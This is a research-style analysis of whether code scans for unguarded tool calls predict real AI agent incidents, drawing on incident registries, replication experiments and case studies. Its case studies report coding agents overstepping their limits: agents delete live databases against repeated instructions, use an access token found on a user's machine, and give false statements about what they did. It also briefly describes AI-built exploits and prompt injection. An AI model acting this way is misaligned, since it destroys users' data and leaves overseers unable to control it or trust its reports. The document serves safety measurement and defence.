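Studies of exploitation count only the flaws that attackers choose to use, so they leave out even severe flaws that no attacker has used. This makes sense for a memory error in an image library, which may do no damage for years if nobody sends the program a malicious picture.

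An agent can misuse an unguarded tool during normal work, without anyone trying to deceive it. For example, a support agent may misread a complaint and refund the wrong customer. The number of such mistakes grows with how much the agent is used, not with how much it interests attackers.

Estimates of accidents are therefore better based on how often the agent makes an unguarded call and how often it gets the call wrong than on the 6 percent of published vulnerabilities with recorded exploitation. That figure does not mean that 94 percent of unguarded calls will never do harm. The older research is still relevant to deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a customer's email, because the attacker still has to find a target and have a reason to choose it.

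### Cheaper exploits

Much of the data on exploitation also comes from years when a skilled person needed days or weeks to write an exploit. That effort was one reason attackers left most vulnerabilities alone, and AI has reduced it. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a system of language model agents that reads a CVE entry, sets up the vulnerable program and writes an exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability.

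The 2026 evidence on agents' own tools is more direct. For more than 10,000 MCP servers, Zha and colleagues automated much of the skilled work of attacking, namely finding dangerous chains of tools and drafting attacks on them. Most of the findings their analysts tested worked as predicted, but the study did not measure the cost of a complete attack on a company.

AI coding agents are also adding to the supply of exploitable code. Yu and colleagues gave their tasks to two agents, Claude Code and SWE-agent, and each attempt cost about $0.90 to $1.40. Between 53 and 56 percent of attempts produced working code that the exploit could still break. The agents had looked at the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of attempts, and 9 percent of their searches contained anything related to security.

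Even someone who can write an exploit for three dollars needs a target that is reachable and worth the trouble, so some flaws may never be exploited. Most of the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But where a server holds customer records or can move money, the small share of flaws that attackers exploited in the past is no longer a good reason to leave a confirmed finding unfixed.

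## Whether scan results track agent incidents

Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no study that scanned the code of AI agents and then recorded which installations had incidents, meaning events in which a running agent's action caused harm. EPSS can predict attacks on published vulnerabilities because its developers have records of past exploitation to learn from, but no comparable record exists for tool calls without guards.

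The closest work compares scans with tests rather than with actual harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) used a language model to read about 6,300 listings of agent skills, which produced 4,246 findings. An agent then ran the skills in a sandbox, and a separate model judged the recorded behaviour, so the outcome is a model's opinion of a test run. The test also missed some dangers. One family of skills includes a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The test agent never ran the script because none of the skill's files mentions it.

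Without a direct study, the best evidence comes from catalogs of incidents and from experiments that recreate them.

### What incident records contain

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and news reports. They merged 602 candidates into 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations of what could happen. A generative AI agent took the action in 336 records, and 81 of these (24 percent) involved realized harm.

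The 24 percent is the share of the registry's 336 records that involve realized harm, and many of the other records describe researchers' demonstrations. The figure does not estimate the risk of deployed agents, because the registry has no count of how many are deployed. It also depends on which records are included. A single research website supplies 75 of the records, and leaving those out raises the share to 31 percent.

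The mix of sources also makes autonomy appear to raise the share of records with realized harm, which is 8 percent for assistants and 54 percent for fully autonomous agents. The table splits the same 336 records into observed events (attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker) and researchers' reports (vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations).

| Autonomy | Observed events | With harm | Researchers' reports | With harm | Overall share with harm |
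|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 | 6 | 76 | 1 | 8% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 52 | 40 | 117 | 0 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 33 | 30 | 26 | 2 | 54% |

At every level of autonomy, most observed events involved harm, and almost none of the researchers' reports did. The overall share of records involving harm differs between levels mainly because researchers' reports make up 92 percent of the records about assistants but only 44 percent of those about fully autonomous agents.

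We can adjust for this by giving every group the overall mix of 94 observed events and 242 researchers' reports. For assistants, the adjusted share is

(94 × 6/7 + 242 × 1/76) / 336 = 25 percent

and the same calculation gives 31 percent for fully autonomous agents. A gap of 46 percentage points shrinks to six. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the whole registry and got 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, in the order of the table. With only two observed events in one group, none of these adjusted figures is precise. Autonomy may well increase risk, but the registry can't show whether it does.

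Adding scan results to such a registry could create the same illusion. For example, researchers might mostly demonstrate attacks on open-source frameworks, which have many calls with no visible guard, while most reports of real harm involve closed products. Calls with no visible guard would then seem to be linked to less harm.

For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also do not report how any guard performed. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in 695 incidents from two other public collections, where reports rarely documented which actions needed approval or how far the agent could act. Those two collections are also incomplete. In a small comparison of incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both collections, out of 20 in one and 16 in the other.

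### Recreating incidents with and without the hazard

An experiment can avoid the problem of mixed sources by changing one thing at a time. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this with ROGUE-AI, a system that tests the cause given in an incident report. It recreates the situation offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the reported hazard.

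One of the replications concerns an agent from the coding platform Replit, which deleted a company's live database in July 2025. The test agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database. Running the tests recreates a table and wipes the records of executives in it. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the records still exist, so the result does not depend on the agent's own account. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

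P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

The researchers started with 253 reports, checked them against their most detailed sources, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each of five current models ran each condition, usually three times. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of control runs. In the Replit case, the models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

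In many of Wang and colleagues' replications, the hazard is in the data that the agent's tools return, such as a configuration file that points to the live database. The program that runs the agent is the same in the dangerous and safe versions. Wang and colleagues did not run a code scanner, but this design suggests that a scan of the program would give the same result for both.

The harm rates come from tests in which researchers exposed agents to a known hazard, so they don't show how often agents meet such hazards at work. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models caused harm in the main runs. The researchers reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of the replications, but that figure includes successes with older or weaker models and with revised versions. They also tried ten of the replications with two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused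 harm in three of 30 runs, all in the same replication.

In one ROGUE-AI replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. When approval depended on the tool's name, the agent caused harm in 15 of 16 runs. When approval depended on a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which the system checked at every call, the agent caused no harm in 16 runs. A scanner that looks only for an approval step would not distinguish the two versions, because both have one.

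### How many incidents a scan could have pointed to

The ROGUE-AI catalog contains 199 incidents that met the study's criteria for replication. Of these, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Only two were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. By contrast, 88 of the 89 researchers' demonstrations in the catalog involved an attacker. A company that set its priorities from demonstrations alone would overlook most of the reported harm.

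The causes of the 72 incidents can be used to estimate roughly how many a scan for missing guards could have flagged. Nobody has scanned the programs involved, so the right-hand column and the estimate below are inferred from the definitions of the causes.

| Cause | Incidents | What a scan might have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient | 23 | The call, but not that it would hit the wrong target |
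| Unchecked authority | 21 | The call and the missing check, if the check belonged in the code |
| Goal overreach, in which the agent went beyond its task | 10 | Probably little |
| Disregard of an instruction | 7 | The call, if no code enforced the instruction |
| Other causes | 11 | Depends on the case |

Unchecked authority means the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower permission that a human process would require. This closely matches the definition of a missing guard, so a scan might have identified the cause of up to 21 of the 72 incidents (29 percent). The upper limit rises to 44 (61 percent) if we include the 23 incidents with a wrong target, where a confirmation step could have given someone a chance to notice the mistake.

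Both figures are probably too high, because some of the missing checks belonged in a database or a cloud account, and some of the agents' code is not public. The labels are also uncertain. When a language model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause in 55 of them.

To show that its flags predict harm, a scanner would have to flag harmful calls clearly more often than calls that never did harm. Flagging the harmful call in all 44 cases would not be enough, because a program that flagged 83 percent of calls at random would flag about 37 of the 44.

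### Three deleted databases

Three well-documented incidents make it possible to consider what a scan would have found. In each, a coding agent deleted a live database.

SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app on Replit when the platform's agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. SaaStr had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the platform had no way to enforce that instruction. SaaStr later recovered its data.

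A scan of Replit's agent would probably have flagged its ability to run commands, which it needs to build apps. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that development and live use shared one database. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would separate the development and live databases. Replit's documentation says the agent now can't modify the live database. Programs find either database through the same setting, `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each environment. A scan of the app's code could therefore give the same result before and after the databases were separated.

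The AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 1152* mentions the freeze, the deletion and the agent's false statements, but not the shared database. Someone working only from that description could not identify the missing guard.

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's live database in April 2026 while working on a test environment. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard let customers undo such deletions for 48 hours, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

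The agent wrote this command while it was working, so a scan of PocketOS's code would probably have found no such call. A scan of Cursor's agent would at most have flagged its general ability to run commands. The broad token and the immediate deletion explain the loss much better than either scan result would. Railway recovered the data and then extended the 48-hour period to its API (Railway, 2026). The extension required no change to the agent's code.

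The hazard also existed before this incident. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reports losing a volume eleven days earlier, and an employee explains that deletion through the API is permanent. No one in the thread mentions whether an agent was involved.

Public accounts of the damage in the PocketOS case differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written summary, reports significant data loss, while Railway says the customer has all its data back. A study that rated the incident's severity from that summary could overstate the lasting harm.

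The third case, from February 2026, involves DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), a post that the AI Incident Database reprints. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that records the cloud resources it manages in a "state file". He had moved to a new computer without this file, so Terraform began to create everything again. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent restored the old state file, which listed the live systems, and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about 24 hours later.

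A scanner might have counted Claude Code's command tool as guarded, because the product can require permission before it runs a command. Grigorev saw that the agent planned to run `terraform destroy` and let it go ahead because the plan seemed logical.

A static scan of the infrastructure code might have helped, though. Terraform files can turn on deletion protection for a database, and a scanner can check whether they do. This protection would probably have stopped the command from deleting the database, and Grigorev turned it on after the incident.

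In all three cases, a scan of the agent's code would at best have flagged a general tool for running commands. Every installation of the same agent has that tool, including those that never had an incident, so its presence doesn't explain why these companies lost their databases. A scan may be more informative for agents whose dangerous actions are written in specific lines of code, such as a shop's refund function, but three publicized cases involving coding agents can't show how much more.

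### How much a common flag can tell

A flag that a scanner puts on nearly every server can hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Let *r* be the share of all servers that will have an incident, *f* the share that the scanner flags, and *s* the share of servers with incidents that it flags. Then

risk of a flagged server = *r* × *s* / *f*

Since *s* cannot exceed 1, a flag can multiply the average risk by at most 1/*f*. Chen and colleagues found that scanners flag 96.89 percent of MCP servers. At that rate, a flag can multiply the risk by at most 1/0.9689, or about 1.03. If the average risk is 1 percent, a flag can raise the estimate to at most 1.03 percent.

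Rarer flags can be more informative. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 MCP server repositories (86 percent), so the risk for flagged repositories can be at most 1.16 times the average. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found security exposures in 15.4 percent of coding-agent setups, so the risk for flagged setups can be at most 6.5 times the average. A rare flag can also be useless, for example if the scanner assigns it at random.

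The absence of a common flag could tell much more than its presence. The risk of a server without a flag is

*r* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers will have an incident and the scanner flags 9,689 of the 10,000. The result depends on how many of the 100 it flags:

| Servers with incidents that have a flag | Risk with a flag | Risk without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 1.03% | 0% |
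| 97 of 100 | 1.00% | 0.96% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.93% | 3.2% |

If the scanner catches every dangerous server, the 311 unflagged servers are safe. If it misses three, the unflagged servers are about as risky as the rest. If it misses ten, the unflagged servers are more than three times as risky as the average server.

Even if none of the 311 servers had an incident, that would be modest evidence that their risk is below average. If each had the average risk of 1 percent, there would still be a 4 percent chance of no incidents among them.

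A scanner may also report nothing because it couldn't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis detected none of the seven written in JavaScript, while running them in a sandbox revealed all seven. One of the three analyzers in *MCP-in-SoS* read at most five files per repository, so a clean result from it would provide little reassurance about a large project.

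### The missing study

A direct study would follow installations rather than repositories. Researchers would scan the exact version that each installation runs and record any safeguards outside the scanned code. They would define an incident in advance and count incidents for a year. Whoever decides which events count as incidents should not know the scan results.

Such a study would have to be large because incidents are probably rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 installations with few flagged calls has an incident in a year, compared with two in 1,000 with many. The standard formula for the number of installations in each group is

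*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the study needs about 23,500 installations per group. It would expect only about 24 incidents in one group and 47 in the other.

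The study is even harder when a flag is very common. If 97 percent of servers are flagged and researchers don't select servers by flag status, they would need roughly 270,000 servers to get enough unflagged ones to compare with the flagged ones.

A case-control study, the design Allodi and Massacci used for exploited vulnerabilities, needs far fewer installations. It would compare installations that had an incident (cases) with similar ones that did not (controls). Suppose the scanner flags 80 percent of the controls, which is odds of 4 to 1, and flagged installations have twice the odds of an incident that unflagged ones have. The odds of a flag among the cases are then 8 to 1, so the scanner flags 8/9 of them, or about 89 percent. With these two proportions, the same formula gives about 257 cases and 257 controls. If the scanner flagged 96.89 percent of the controls, the study would need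 about 1,530 of each.

The public incident catalogs are too small for a case-control study of whether scan results track agent incidents. The Agent Incident Registry has 81 cases of realized harm in which a generative agent acted, and ROGUE-AI's catalog has 72, with some incidents in both. If scans flagged 80 percent of controls, the study would need about 98 cases even with unlimited controls. It would also need the source code of every agent involved.

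Hosting platforms, gateway operators and insurers may be better placed to run the study, because they can count the installations that had no incident. They would need to scan the code as it was before each incident. For example, DataTalks.Club now has deletion protection, so a scan of its current infrastructure code would show a safeguard that was missing when the agent deleted the database.

The study should also compare the scanner with a simpler predictor, such as the number of tool calls an installation makes in a week. Busy agents have more chances to do harm and may also have more code to flag. If the number of flagged calls predicts incidents no better than the total number of calls, the scan does not improve the forecast.

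### Popularity and reporting

Popularity can make flags seem more predictive of incidents than they are. *Context Matters* (2026) found at least one flagged skill in 46 percent of 8,451 repositories. The share was 51 percent for repositories with more than 1,000 stars and 61 percent for those with more than 1,000 installs. This is likely because popular repositories contain more skills, as the rate for individual skills varies little with popularity. Popular repositories also have more users to experience and report incidents.

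In an invented example, popular programs have a 20 percent chance of a reported incident and other programs have a 2 percent chance, whether or not a scan has flagged them.

| Programs | Flagged | Incidents | Not flagged | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 600 | 120 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Others | 4,050 | 81 (2%) | 4,950 | 99 (2%) |
| All | 4,650 | 201 (4.3%) | 5,350 | 179 (3.3%) |

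Overall, flagged programs average 29 percent more incidents than unflagged ones, although the flag makes no difference within either group. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing programs with similar numbers of installations and levels of use.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* found that the odds of its scanner detecting a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills without them. Scripts can also do more damage than written instructions alone, so a fair comparison would match skills with scripts to other skills with scripts.

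Reporting can also make the comparison circular. If a researcher scans a group of programs, investigates the flagged ones and publishes the flaws, flagged programs will have more published flaws partly because someone looked there. Padilla's 68 reports show how much one person's testing can add to the public record. A study of scan results should use outcomes reported by people who had not seen the scan.

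### Security advisories as an interim outcome

Until better incident data exist, researchers could test whether scans predict security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities in software packages. GitHub's advisories name the affected package and versions, so researchers can scan the vulnerable code.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories that mention language model components, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They judged that 260 of these affect packages built or commonly used for language model systems, then classified a random sample of 100. Twenty involved "excessive agency", meaning that a model had too much autonomy or too many permissions. This category is the closest to a missing guard, but many of its advisories describe an ordinary coding flaw that lets an attacker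 insert commands.

If the sample is typical, about 52 of the 260 advisories involve excessive agency. At that rate, collecting the 257 cases for the study above would take more than five years. The number of advisories may well grow, but researchers would have to classify them by hand, because GitHub's records have no field for whether a language model was involved.

Missing dates and review delays also make vulnerability records harder to use. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled only 24 validated vulnerabilities in MCP software, and most of the records lack an exact publication date. Without one, a researcher can't be sure that a scan used code from before the disclosure. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cites an earlier study of 288,604 GitHub advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or 8 percent. GitHub reviewed advisories that came directly from software projects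 faster than those from the US government's vulnerability database. A study limited to reviewed advisories could therefore miss some flaws because of where people reported them.

Within these limits, a study of advisories could show whether scanners flag packages that are later found to have serious flaws. It would not measure harm, and it would leave out most incidents that involve no attacker. The three database deletions, for example, probably produced no package advisories, because their causes were a shared database, a broad access token and an old state file.
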